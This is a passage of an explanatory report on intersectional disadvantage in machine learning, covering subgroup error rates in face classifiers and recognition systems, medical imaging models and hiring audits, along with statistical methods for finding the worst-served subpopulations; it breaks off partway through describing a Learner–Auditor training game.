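# Intersectional disadvantage in machine learning: finding the subpopulations a model serves worst

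## Model errors, subgroups and intersectional disadvantage

Intersectional disadvantage in machine learning occurs when a model performs poorly on people who combine several traits, such as Black women over 60, although its results for each trait alone look acceptable or at least much better. It matters wherever institutions use models to make decisions about people, such as drug doses, loans and police searches. The term comes from American legal scholarship of the 1980s, which criticized courts for treating race and sex discrimination as separate matters and so missing people who faced both.

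### How an average hides people

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. To test the rule, an evaluator runs the model on test data, which are cases with known answers that were not used in training. Each case gets a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model was. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. For a quantity such as a drug dose, evaluators often square the difference between the predicted dose and the right one, so a miss of 4 milligrams counts four times as much as a miss of 2.

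Developers usually quote a model's average performance, which weights each group by its share of the test data. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of cases in a group that makes up 95% of the test data, and on 40% of cases in the remaining 5%. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or just under 3%, so a vendor can truthfully advertise 97% accuracy despite the 40% error rate in the smaller group. If the test data held half as many members of that group, the overall error rate would fall to about 2%, although the model would be no more accurate for either group.

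The obvious remedy is to calculate the average separately for each subgroup, meaning the people who share stated attribute values, such as women or people over 60. This helps, but the average for women combines results for very different women, so it can still hide poor performance for some of them.

### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who named the problem, argued in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) that antidiscrimination law worked along a single axis, either race or sex. In practice, courts modeled race discrimination on the experience of Black men and sex discrimination on that of white women.

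Crenshaw's leading example is a suit that five Black women brought in 1975 against General Motors and their union over layoffs at the company's assembly plant in St. Louis. The union contract required the company to lay off its newest workers first. The women argued that this rule perpetuated past discrimination, since the plant had kept them from building up seniority. The Eighth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), gives the employment figures. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, and late that year they were 155 of about 8,500 workers. In January 1974 layoffs cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

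The trial court rejected the sex discrimination claim partly on the grounds that General Motors had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so there was no past exclusion of women for the seniority rule to perpetuate. Those women were white and worked in the "cushion room", which made seats and upholstery and employed no Black women. Because the court looked at the hiring record for women as a whole, it could not see from that record what had happened to Black women.

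According to the Eighth Circuit, the trial court accepted that the women had viable race claims but wanted another judge to hear them together with a pending race case against the company. When that judge refused, the court dismissed the claims without prejudice, which left the women free to bring them again. So neither the hiring of Black men nor the record for Black workers as a whole defeated the women's race claims; the danger was that a general race case would overlook what was particular to them. The women had opposed combining the cases because theirs was not purely a race claim, and Crenshaw notes that the other case never addressed the seniority system. The appeal judges did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning and reversed part of its decision, but upheld the rest on other grounds.

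Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one or more directions may hit a person standing in the middle. Black women may face the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, both together, or discrimination specific to Black women. Crenshaw therefore writes that intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

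An evaluator has to distinguish separate effects that add up from an interaction between traits. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the first. Suppose a language model rates a woman three points higher on anxiety than a reference person, and a Muslim four points higher on depression. If the model just adds these shifts, a Muslim woman is five points from the reference (the diagonal of a three-by-four rectangle), further than either trait alone would put her, even though the traits don't interact. An interaction is whatever remains after the separate effects have been added up, and detecting one reliably takes its own statistical test. A search for the worst-off should also count people whom a model serves badly only because separate effects add up.

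A combined group, such as Black women, may contain too few cases to measure how well a model serves it. A similar problem arose in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, another case that Crenshaw discusses. The judges let a Black woman use statistics on Black women only. They calculated that promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and they would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. Evaluating a model on a broader group provides more cases but can hide poor performance for some people within that group.

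Later scholars extended intersectionality to nationality, class, disability and sexual orientation. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) applied this tradition to machine learning in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. They warn that intersectionality requires more than dividing people by several attributes at once. Poverty and discrimination can shape the recorded outcomes themselves. A model that predicts students' grades equally well for every subgroup may reproduce the effects of hardship on those grades. A search for high loss will not find that harm, because loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded outcomes.

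### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the issue famous in machine learning. It tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test faces were overwhelmingly light-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They used dermatologists' six-point scale for skin type to sort the faces into lighter and darker. The error rates were as follows:

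| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
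| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product had an error rate of 10.7% for women, 12.9% for darker-skinned people and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Its error rate was zero for lighter-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 6.0% for darker-skinned men. If the effects of gender and skin color added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would have been only 7.7%. Face++ served darker-skinned men better than any other group, but its error rate for darker-skinned people as a whole was 16.5%. An engineer who saw only the single-trait results would have wrongly looked for a general difficulty with darker-skinned faces.

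The overall error rate also depended on the mix of faces in the test set. In IJB-A, an existing collection, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. With that mix and the same four subgroup error rates, Microsoft's overall error would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

To test whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and consistent and the skin tones varied. Microsoft's classifier had an error rate there of 23.8% for darker-skinned women and zero for everyone else. This answers most of the concern about photo quality, though the sample was small for some groups, with only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

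### What later tests found

The three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with two more companies and found that the original three had cut their error on darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, one of the two additions, erred on 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's on 6.60% and 22.50%, much as the original three had in the first study. Companies could evidently fix the problem once somebody had measured it in their own product.

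Gender classifiers still show intersectional disadvantage. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports tests of three openly available classifiers on faces from two AI image generators. On the older generator's faces, InsightFace classified only 39.5% of Black women correctly and DeepFace only 32.5%. On the newer generator's faces, both reached 58.5%. Both classifiers did worst on Black women. A generated face's gender is defined only by the prompt that produced it, so some of these errors might be the generator's. But the third classifier, FairFace, scored at least 95.5% for women of every race, which suggests that most of the errors came from InsightFace and DeepFace themselves.

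Face recognition systems decide whether two photographs show the same person. The US standards institute, NIST, reported in 2019 that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Black women drew more false matches when algorithms searched a database of 1.6 million American mugshots, according to the NIST announcement reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019). Some algorithms had no such gap, and those that performed most equally across groups were also among the most accurate.

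A recent British test nearly repeats the pattern of 2018. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the Cognitec software that police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a candidate above a similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 2.7% of searches overall, 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The test included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points, but the gap between Black women and Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

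Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the software then found the right person in 91.9% of searches where that person was in the database, down from 99.0%. Black men had the lowest rate, 83.0%, so which group was worst off depended on which type of error the laboratory counted.

Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that police were running an old version of the software, and that Cognitec says upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office stresses in its *Summary* (2025) that trained staff check every match, and announces that the government has bought a replacement algorithm. It reports that the new algorithm has accurate settings at which results do not differ significantly between groups.

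A test can show no significant difference between groups simply because it recorded too few errors. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of cameras that scan passers-by, found no significant difference between groups in false alerts at a threshold of 55, where only three of the 401 test subjects triggered one. At thresholds of 50 and below, false alerts were more common and the differences were significant.

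### How bad, and for whom

All these studies began with a short list of groups. To look beyond such a list, this report borrows some terms from *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024). The core attributes, Z, are the variables over which the evaluator wants the model to perform evenly. In the Microsoft example they are skin type and gender, but they may also describe the task, such as the length of a document the model has to summarize. The conditional risk, μ(Z), is the model's expected loss on cases with given values of those attributes. The best estimate of this risk for Microsoft's product on darker-skinned women is 0.208.

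The attributes that define a subgroup need not be categorical. Li and colleagues take a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and plot its conditional risk by age, by race, and by both together. The joint plot shows large differences between groups. Because age is continuous, nobody can say in advance where one group should end and the next begin.

A subpopulation is any part of the data, whether or not it has a short description. Darker-skinned women are both a subgroup and a subpopulation, while the set of all darker-skinned women plus a random third of the darker-skinned men is only a subpopulation. This set makes up about 30% of the faces, and Microsoft's error rate on it is about 17%. No evaluator would list such a set as a test group, but a method that considers every subpopulation above a minimum size includes it automatically.

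An evaluator may then want to know how badly the model serves the worst-off subpopulation, or who is in it. The first is the highest average conditional risk in any subpopulation above the minimum size, and it may be enough to decide whether to release the model. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of face-recognition algorithms, gives a simpler measure, which is each algorithm's worst false match rate across a fixed set of regions, age groups and sexes. Repairing the model, or warning the people it fails, also requires a description of those people.

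Even a sound estimate of the loss on the worst 5% of cases may not identify who is affected, because no short rule may describe them. A correct description of a poorly served group may also miss a smaller group within it that is served even worse. *Gender Shades* identified darker-skinned women as the worst-served of four groups, but it did not divide the groups by age, so it could not show whether the older women among them fared worse still.

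## Why groups chosen in advance miss the worst-served people

Evaluators usually choose their test groups before they look at the errors, based on the law, custom or whatever the dataset records. This prevents anyone from drawing a group to fit the model's mistakes, but the people the model serves worst may not match any listed group. High and low errors can average out within every listed group, or the errors may depend more on the task than on the person. An age or income cut-off can split the affected people between two groups. Sometimes the dataset doesn't record what they have in common.

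### Errors that cancel

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) give a simple example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their hypothetical population is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A model approves loans for every Black man and every white woman, and for nobody else. Half of each gender and half of each race get loans. A test that compares only races or only genders would therefore show equal approval rates, even though no Black woman or white man gets a loan.

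Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party, but models can also become unfair in this way by accident. They found similar violations when they applied standard training methods to real data.

Testing race and gender together exposes this pattern at once. With a third attribute, though, the same trick can defeat tests of pairs. Suppose a model summarizes documents for people in two racial groups and two income bands, and the documents are either short or long. Each of the eight combinations makes up 12.5% of the data, and the error rate is the share of summaries with a serious mistake:

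| People | Short documents | Long documents | Both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, higher income | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Group A, lower income | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Group B, higher income | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Group B, lower income | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Everyone | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Changing any one attribute switches the error rate between 5% and 25%. A test group defined by only one or two of the three attributes therefore contains equal numbers of low-error and high-error cells. All eighteen such groups, six defined by one attribute and twelve by two, have an error rate of exactly 15%. Yet the model makes five times as many mistakes on half of the cases as on the other half. This difference comes entirely from the interaction between the three attributes.

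The construction works for any number of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a model could pass every test on groups defined by nine of them and still fail groups defined by all ten. Each of the 1,024 full combinations would hold about 0.1% of the data, which is one reason auditing many groups is hard.

Real errors will rarely cancel out exactly, because that requires the table's cells to be equal in size. If 70% of every group's documents were long, two of the four groups of people would have an error rate of 19% and the other two 11%. An evaluator who crossed race with income would then notice a problem, but would underestimate and misdescribe it. Lower-income people in group B would look badly served, although the model does very well on their short documents. Tests of race, income or length alone would still show 15% everywhere. *Gender Shades* found a partial version of this,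 since averaging the results for darker-skinned people combined good results for men with bad ones for women.

### When the task matters more than the person

If the evaluator in this example had not thought of document length, crossing race with income would have produced 15% for all four groups, and dividing income or race more finely would not have helped. Core attributes can describe the task, as document length does here. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which summary quality varied with traits of the document, including where the important information was and how widely it was scattered.

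In medical imaging, the way staff take a picture can affect a model's performance more than some patient characteristics do. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. The model detected 48% of cases in men and 46% in women, so a test by sex would have shown little difference. But it detected 59% of cases when the beam passed through the patient from back to front, and only 46% when it passed from front to back, which magnifies the outline of the heart.

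Demographic traits still mattered. The model found 60% of cases in Black patients and 43% in white patients, but it also raised false alarms for 11% of healthy Black patients and 6% of healthy white patients.

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, cross demographic attributes with features of the picture. They audited models that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using three public collections of faces. Depending on the collection, they combined traits such as race and age with lighting, image quality, and accessories such as glasses. The accuracy of their first model, a standard image-recognition network, was as follows:

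| Collection | Overall | Worst single picture feature | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright lighting) | 65.9% |
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low image quality) | 71.7% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blur) | 91.4% |

On UTKFace, the network scored more than 20 percentage points lower on its worst combination of image features than on its worst single feature. A newer type of network did better on UTKFace, scoring 74.2% on its worst combination, but no better on the other two datasets.

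These results don't fully establish that demographic testing would have missed the problem. Aslam and colleagues do not report results for race alone or age alone, so it is unclear how much of the 26-point gap on UTKFace an ordinary audit would have found. Their crossed groups also leave out gender, the trait the model predicts, so a high error rate on one gender could be offset by a low rate on the other within each group. The worst group may also be very small. Its score of 65.91% would match 29 correct answers out of 44, and with 44 faces the margin of error is about 14 points either way. When many small groups are compared, the lowest score will also be partly due to chance.

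In the CelebA row, the model is right on 89.3% of blurry pictures, but its accuracy on the worst combination of attributes is 91.4%. However the blurry pictures are divided, accuracy on at least one part must be 89.3% or less. Either the combinations did not include blur, or the blurry ones fell below the minimum group size that Aslam and colleagues applied but do not state. So crossing attributes can also miss badly served cases that a simpler test had already found.

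### Cut-offs on continuous attributes

Continuous attributes such as age and income need cut-offs. As *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out, an evaluator could treat every year of age as a separate group, or use three bands with cut-offs at 30 and 60, and the choice can greatly affect how much bias the test finds.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 30% for people aged 55 to 64 and 10% for everyone else, and that the test data contain equal numbers of people at every age from 40 to 79. If an evaluator splits people at age 60, each group covers five high-error years of age and fifteen low-error ones, so both groups have an error rate of 15%. The evaluator would report that age makes no difference, although a quarter of the people face three times the error rate of the rest. Cut-offs at 55 and 65 would have revealed the problem, but nobody could have known in advance to use them.

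Bissoto and colleagues split their patients at age 60 and found an accuracy of 0.91 below that age and 0.84 above it. Two bands are too few to show whether accuracy declines steadily with age or drops sharply at 80. Aslam and colleagues likewise measured brightness and sharpness as continuous quantities, then divided each into low, medium and high.

According to *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025), machine-learning researchers often treat attributes as categories because this is convenient for their algorithms, while social scientists more often keep them continuous. A study of traffic citations, for instance, may describe race as a percentage of an area's population.

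Narrower age bands would help, but each would contain fewer people, and fewer still when the evaluator crosses age with another attribute. Another option is to derive the boundaries from the data. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, do this for skin tone, which they measure as a color. They argue that fixed categories such as "lighter" and "darker" cannot suit every task, since different models may fail on different ranges of skin tone.

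Their method looks at how often each group gets a positive outcome. For a given number of groups, it chooses the division that maximizes

Σ (group's share of people) × (group's positive rate − overall positive rate)²

On two collections of face photographs, this method revealed more detailed patterns than the usual preset groups did. Its measure compares outcomes rather than errors, though a user could substitute a different measure.

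Weighting by size can cause the method to miss a small group that is served badly. With two groups, the sum equals π(1 − π) times the squared gap between their positive rates, where π is one group's share. Suppose the 5% of people with the darkest skin get a positive outcome 20% of the time and everyone else averages 60%. Separating that 5% scores 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.4², or 0.0076. If the darker half has a rate of 48% and the lighter half 68%, an even split scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.01. The method would choose the even split and leave the worst-off 5% inside a much larger group. Allowing more groups would reduce this risk, but the user has to choose how many.

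### Attributes that nobody recorded

An evaluator can't compare groups defined by an attribute that is missing from the data. Tomar (2025) writes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that most institutions that audit their models lack complete demographic data. Some never collected it, some have inconsistent records, and some serve people who decline to provide it.

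The gaps may also be larger for some groups than for others. In one of Tomar's simulations, the largest combination of race and sex keeps half of its labels, and every other combination keeps an eighth. One of these other groups with 200 people would have about 25 labels left. Tomar does not report results for groups with fewer than 25 cases, so an audit using only those labels would omit slightly smaller groups.

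Outsiders can learn little about such groups from the public summaries of medical devices. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 25 summaries (3.6%) gave the race or ethnicity of the people tested or of the intended users. Six (0.9%) gave socioeconomic data and 134 (19.4%) gave ages. A summary can include race without reporting accuracy by race, so the number that report accuracy by race is at most 25 and may well be lower.

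*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined a longer list of 903 devices. The makers of 505 had reported a clinical performance study. Of those studies, 145 included information on sex subgroups (16% of all 903 devices) and 117 on age subgroups (13%).

Journal articles fill few of these gaps. For *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026), Walston, Takita and colleagues collected 545 studies of radiology products on the market. Researchers counted patients by sex, age or race in 392 of the studies, but reported both the size of the groups and the product's results for them in only 77. They did so for race or ethnicity in only 8. A study counted toward the 77 if it gave results for any one of the three traits, so even those studies may not have tested combinations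 of traits. Walston and colleagues found no clear improvement over time.

They also calculated how badly a product could serve a group without contradicting its published average. The product with the most studies, Lunit Insight CXR, found 84% of cases on average, and women made up 47% of the patients. If women also made up 47% of those who were ill, and all the missed cases were in women, the product would have found only 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%, of the cases in women. Asian patients typically made up about 14% of the datasets that recorded race. If they made up the same share of those who were ill, the product could have missed every case among them and still found 84% overall, though nothing suggests that it is anywhere near this bad.

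Reporting to the FDA may be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 gave race or ethnicity. Makers may also have run tests that the public summaries leave out. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no bias assessment for 91.3% of devices, but cautions that the summaries may omit information that makers gave the agency.

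FDA staff have recommended that developers record much more than demographics. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists family history, the reason for the exam, disease type, lesion size, and the scanner's manufacturer and model. With these records, an evaluator could at least test for failures that depend on the task.

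### A search through the chest X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues also looked for groups in their X-rays without naming any in advance. They used slice discovery, an automated search for parts of the data on which a model performs poorly. Their version sorted images into 15 clusters by each image's general visual features and the heart model's prediction for it. They formed the clusters on one set of images, then assigned the 22,281 test images to them.

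Accuracy in the 15 discovered groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 (0.90 in the study's abstract). In 17 groups based on recorded attributes, such as sex, age, race and beam direction, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 (0.95 in the study's table). The worst discovered group therefore had far lower accuracy than any group based on recorded attributes.

Much of that difference, however, comes from how many patients in each group were ill. The share with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% in the discovered groups, but only from 10% to 24% in the others. Overall, the model finds 47% of cases and clears 94% of healthy patients, so its accuracy falls as the share of ill patients rises. If those rates held in every group, its accuracy would be 0.90 where 8% of patients were ill and 0.65 where 61% were, which is nearly the whole observed range.

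Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that illness rates may explain part of the range in accuracy, but they argue that illness rates cannot explain why the share of cases found also varied, from 10% to 98%. Using the model's predictions in the clustering can explain that variation. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model flagged almost everybody, finding 98% of the ill patients and clearing only 2% of the healthy ones. Judging by the model's overall rates, a little under 60% of the patients it flags are ill, so any group of flagged patients will have an accuracy of around 0.6, whoever they are. Putting so many detected cases into one group also lowers the share of cases found in the others.

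*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier study by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, reports a more dramatic result that calls for the same caution. Its search found a group of 738 pictures of skin lesions on which a cancer-detection model was right only 5% of the time. Nearly all the errors were false alarms, since 721 of the lesions were benign, and the clustering had again used the model's predictions. Still, dividing the pictures by the recorded size or color of the lesion had not revealed this failure.

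A test with planted faults gives better evidence that such a search can work. Bissoto and colleagues added two marks, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, to some X-rays. In the training data, each mark appeared on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the rest, which encouraged the model to rely on the marks. In the test data, both marks were equally common in ill and healthy patients. An evaluator who knew only about the lines would have found some difference in accuracy but missed a much larger one from the tags. The search had no information about either mark, yet it separated all four combinations of the marks. The marks were designed to have a strong effect, and a subtler fault would be harder to find.

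In the unaltered X-rays, the discovered groups matched the direction and angle of the picture, and the presence of tubes and other devices, more closely than they matched demographic traits. The group with the second-lowest accuracy, 0.76, contained many patients with pacemakers. Only 200 of the test images had a label for pacemakers, so an evaluator relying on the recorded attributes could hardly have found this group. Bissoto and colleagues later used the group to retrain the model.

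The recorded attributes only partly explain other differences in accuracy, even though the collection is unusually well annotated. Two of the discovered groups consist mainly of X-rays taken from the side and have similar recorded attributes, though one also has an unusually high share of healthy patients and men. The model's accuracy was 0.91 in that group and 0.85 in the other.

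## Testing every combination of attributes

The obvious way to avoid missing a group is to record every attribute that might matter and calculate the model's error rate for each combination. This reveals errors that cancel out in broader groups. But each new attribute multiplies the number of groups that the same test cases are divided among.

Testing every combination of only two attributes is practical enough for regulators to ask for it. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in December 2021, bars employers from using automated hiring tools that haven't had a bias audit in the past year, as the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). In a 2022 draft, the *Statement of Basis and Purpose of Proposed Rule*, the department told auditors to calculate the selection rate for each race/ethnicity and sex category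 that employers report to the federal government. Those reports count workers by race or ethnicity within each sex, so Black women have their own category. The list of categories is short because it leaves out age, disability and every other attribute. Selection rates also don't measure errors, so a tool could select the same share of every category and still choose the wrong people in one of them.

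### How quickly the groups multiply

Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵, or 1,024, groups. A test set of 10,000 people has about ten people per group. If the model's true error rate is 15% in every group, the standard error of each group's measured rate is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 10), or about 11 percentage points. By chance alone, about a fifth of the groups would have no errors, and one in twenty would have a measured error rate of 40% or more. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 320 people per group, or roughly 330,000 test cases.

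In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes (such as whether a person is white), three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Together these make 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12, or 2,592, groups. They call this count conservative, since Europe has more nationalities and ethnic groups, and the list omits age.

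Real groups also differ greatly in size, which makes it even harder to measure how well a model serves the smallest ones. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a test set of 5,000 from the hospital records of people with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Combining race, age and gender produced only 32 groups, but 8 of them had fewer than 10 people and nearly half had fewer than 25. Evaluators tend to drop such groups or merge them into "other".

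### How much data a full test needs

A better calculation cannot remove this problem. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who only wants to know whether a model treats any group differently, without measuring every group precisely. Each group's gap is the absolute difference between its rate and the average rate. The rate might be the share of people who get a positive decision, or the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags. The auditor has to tell a model with no gaps from one whose largest gap is at least ε.

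If there are |G| equally common groups, the number of randomly drawn test cases that the auditor needs grows in proportion to

|G| / ε²

Detecting a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases from the affected group. Only one in every |G| random cases comes from that group, and the auditor does not know which group it is.

Their result also gives a minimum error for any test. With the 1,024 groups and 10,000 cases above and a gap of 10 percentage points, the average of a test's false alarm and miss rates is at least 20% in the hardest situations, compared with 50% for guessing. Reducing this average to 1% would take at least 33,500 cases, and a practical test might need more.

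### Averaging over the worst groups

Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore propose replacing the single largest gap with an easier target, the average gap among the worst-treated groups that together carry a set share of the total weight, say 10%. This is a form of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure used in finance for the average of the worst outcomes. The auditor chooses the weights, which may be each group's share of the population or the same for every group.

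An auditor can test whether error rates differ between groups without estimating the rate for any one group. The test uses pairs of people from the same group. Suppose the model is wrong for 15% of people in every group. It will then be wrong for both people in a pair 0.15², or 2.25%, of the time. If the error rate is instead 60% in a tenth of the groups and 10% in the rest, the average is still 15%, but the model will be wrong for both people 0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 4.5%, of the time. An excess of shared errors shows that the groups differ, even if the auditor has only two people from each of a few groups.

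Such pairs turn up early in a random sample, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. With 1,024 equally common groups, a sample of 40 people will more likely than not include two from the same group. The number of cases needed therefore grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that when the groups have equal weights, no test on a random sample can improve on this growth rate.

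With unequal weights, the number of test cases required grows with (Σ w^(2/3))^(3/2), where w is a group's weight. This is never more than the square root of the number of groups, and it is much less when a few groups have most of the weight. To reach this number, the auditor samples each group in proportion to w^(2/3). A group with a thousandth of another's weight then supplies a hundredth as many cases, so the auditor tests more people from small groups than a random sample would include.

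The savings may not appear at every scale, because the full formula has a second term. This term grows only with the cube root of the number of groups, but it rises steeply as the gap or the chosen share gets smaller. For a gap of 10 points and the worst 10% of groups, it makes the guarantee worse than the full test's until there are about a million groups, ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have numbers that large in mind, but an evaluator with a thousand groups has to rely on their simulations rather than the guarantee.

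If the auditor can choose whom to test, the number of people needed no longer depends on the number of groups. The auditor picks groups at random, with probability proportional to their weights, and tests two people from each. The proof assumes that the auditor can find two people from any group picked, which may be difficult for the rarest groups. It also requires every group's weight to be below a small multiple of ε⁴. For a gap of 10 points, ε is 0.1 and ε⁴ is 0.0001, so the proof applies only when there are many thousands of groups.

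In a simulation with 1,024 equally weighted groups, this method was almost perfect with only 100 cases. But the disparity was easy to find, because a fifth of the groups got a positive decision 5% of the time, while the rest got one 50% of the time.

The drawback of these savings is that an average can hide one badly served group. Suppose that 1,023 groups have an error rate of 15%, one has 75%, and all have equal weight. The largest gap is 60 points, but the average gap among the worst 10% of groups, about 102 of them, is only 0.6 points. Because the average can never exceed the largest gap, a large average shows that some group has a gap at least that large, but a small average does not rule one out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their test could overlook rare groups, though they expect this to be uncommon in practice. The test also gives only a yes or a no, so after a yes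 the auditor still has to find the affected groups.

### Searching a structured class of groups

Kearns and colleagues, who described fairness gerrymandering, search for the worst group with a learning algorithm instead of listing all the groups. They consider only groups defined by a fixed type of rule, such as a list of conditions ("Black, female and over 60") or a weighted score of the attributes with a cut-off. Some restriction is necessary because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of exactly those people it gets wrong. The class of rules can still be infinite, and nobody has to choose age bands in advance.

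They score each group as

(group's share of people) × |group's rate − overall rate|

and a model passes if no group in the class scores above a limit, γ. The rate may again be the share of positive decisions or the false positive rate. For false positives, the group's share counts only those members whose true answer is no.

Kearns and colleagues say that sample size is not a large obstacle, because with d yes-or-no attributes, the number of cases the auditor needs grows with d, not with the 2^d combinations. This doesn't conflict with the result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which concerns a different quantity. Kearns and colleagues multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, so a group with 0.1% of the people and a gap of 40 percentage points scores only 0.0004. An auditor whose sample is only large enough to estimate scores to within 0.01 learns nothing useful about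 that group.

The computation is harder, since there may be far too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues show that finding an unfairly treated group amounts to predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. The group's score is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. Guessing "approved" for every member of the group and "refused" for everyone else is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing without the attributes. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions from these attributes better than chance picks out a group that the model treats differently.

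Learning theorists call this task weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than chance without assuming that any available rule fits the data well. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always do this, even when the rules are simple lists of conditions or weighted scores, so no efficient algorithm can always audit a model for such groups either.

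This is a worst-case result. Common methods such as logistic regression often learn good rules from real data, and when they do, they can also find unfairly treated groups. But if such a method finds no violation, the auditor cannot tell whether the model is fair or the method missed a group.

Kearns and colleagues use the search to train fairer models as well, by setting up a game between two algorithms, a Learner and an Auditor. In the version they tested, each round goes as follows:

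1. The Learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of prediction errors and fairness penalties, given the average of the Auditor's past penalties.
2. The Auditor looks at the average behavior of the Learner's past classifiers and finds the group with the highest score. If the score is above γ, the Auditor imposes a penalty for that group.

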